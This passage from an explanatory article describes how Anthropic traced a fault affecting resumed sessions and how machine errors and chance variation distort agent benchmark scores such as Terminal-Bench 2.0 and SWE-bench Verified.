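Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The fault appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and internal use had all failed to catch it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April, 15 days after release.

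Operators also misread the signals they had. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, after it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, but at first it could hardly distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. Each of the three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. An average can hide such a fault. Suppose users complain about 2% of sessions, and a fault triples that rate in the 5% of sessions that resume after a break. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%. A separate chart for resumed sessions would show the jump to 6%, and a chart of their cache misses might have revealed this fault on the first day.

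On 16 April, Anthropic released an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, the company ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

### When a benchmark blames the model for the machine

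Benchmarks for agents have the same weakness. If a machine kills a run for lack of memory, the unsolved task counts against the model unless someone checks why the run ended. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

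The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any run that went over it, even for a moment. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests of the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of resources. The results for three of those levels were as follows:

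| Resources allowed | Runs lost to machine errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about +2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Preventing crashes explains only part of the gain. Up to three times the recommended amount, far fewer runs crashed but the score hardly moved, because most of the agents that crashed were heading for a wrong answer anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from agents that could now use methods that need more resources. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of software packages. Under the strict limit, they ran out of memory before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics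 from scratch and needed very little memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the machine kills the run. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups match.

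Controlled comparisons have measured the benefit of only a few of these practices. Extra memory is one, and small-scale tests also compared results with and without hard caps and AgentCgroup's memory control. The advice on cost alerts, loop detection, traces, heartbeats and combined signals comes mostly from practitioners, who seldom count the faults they caught or the false alarms they caused. Much of this advice is sensible, and the arithmetic of false alarms applies to any system. But to find out which alerts arrive in time, researchers would have to introduce known faults into live agent runs and record how long each alert took, how often it was false and whether the operator could still save the run.

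Scores vary by chance even without machine errors. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Averaging over more runs reduces that variation, but it doesn't remove the error caused by a memory limit that kills the same heavy tasks every time.

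Leaving out the affected tasks can also distort the score. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on its results on the missing 23. If tasks drop out because they need a lot of memory, the remaining tasks will also favour agents that work best on tasks that need little memory.
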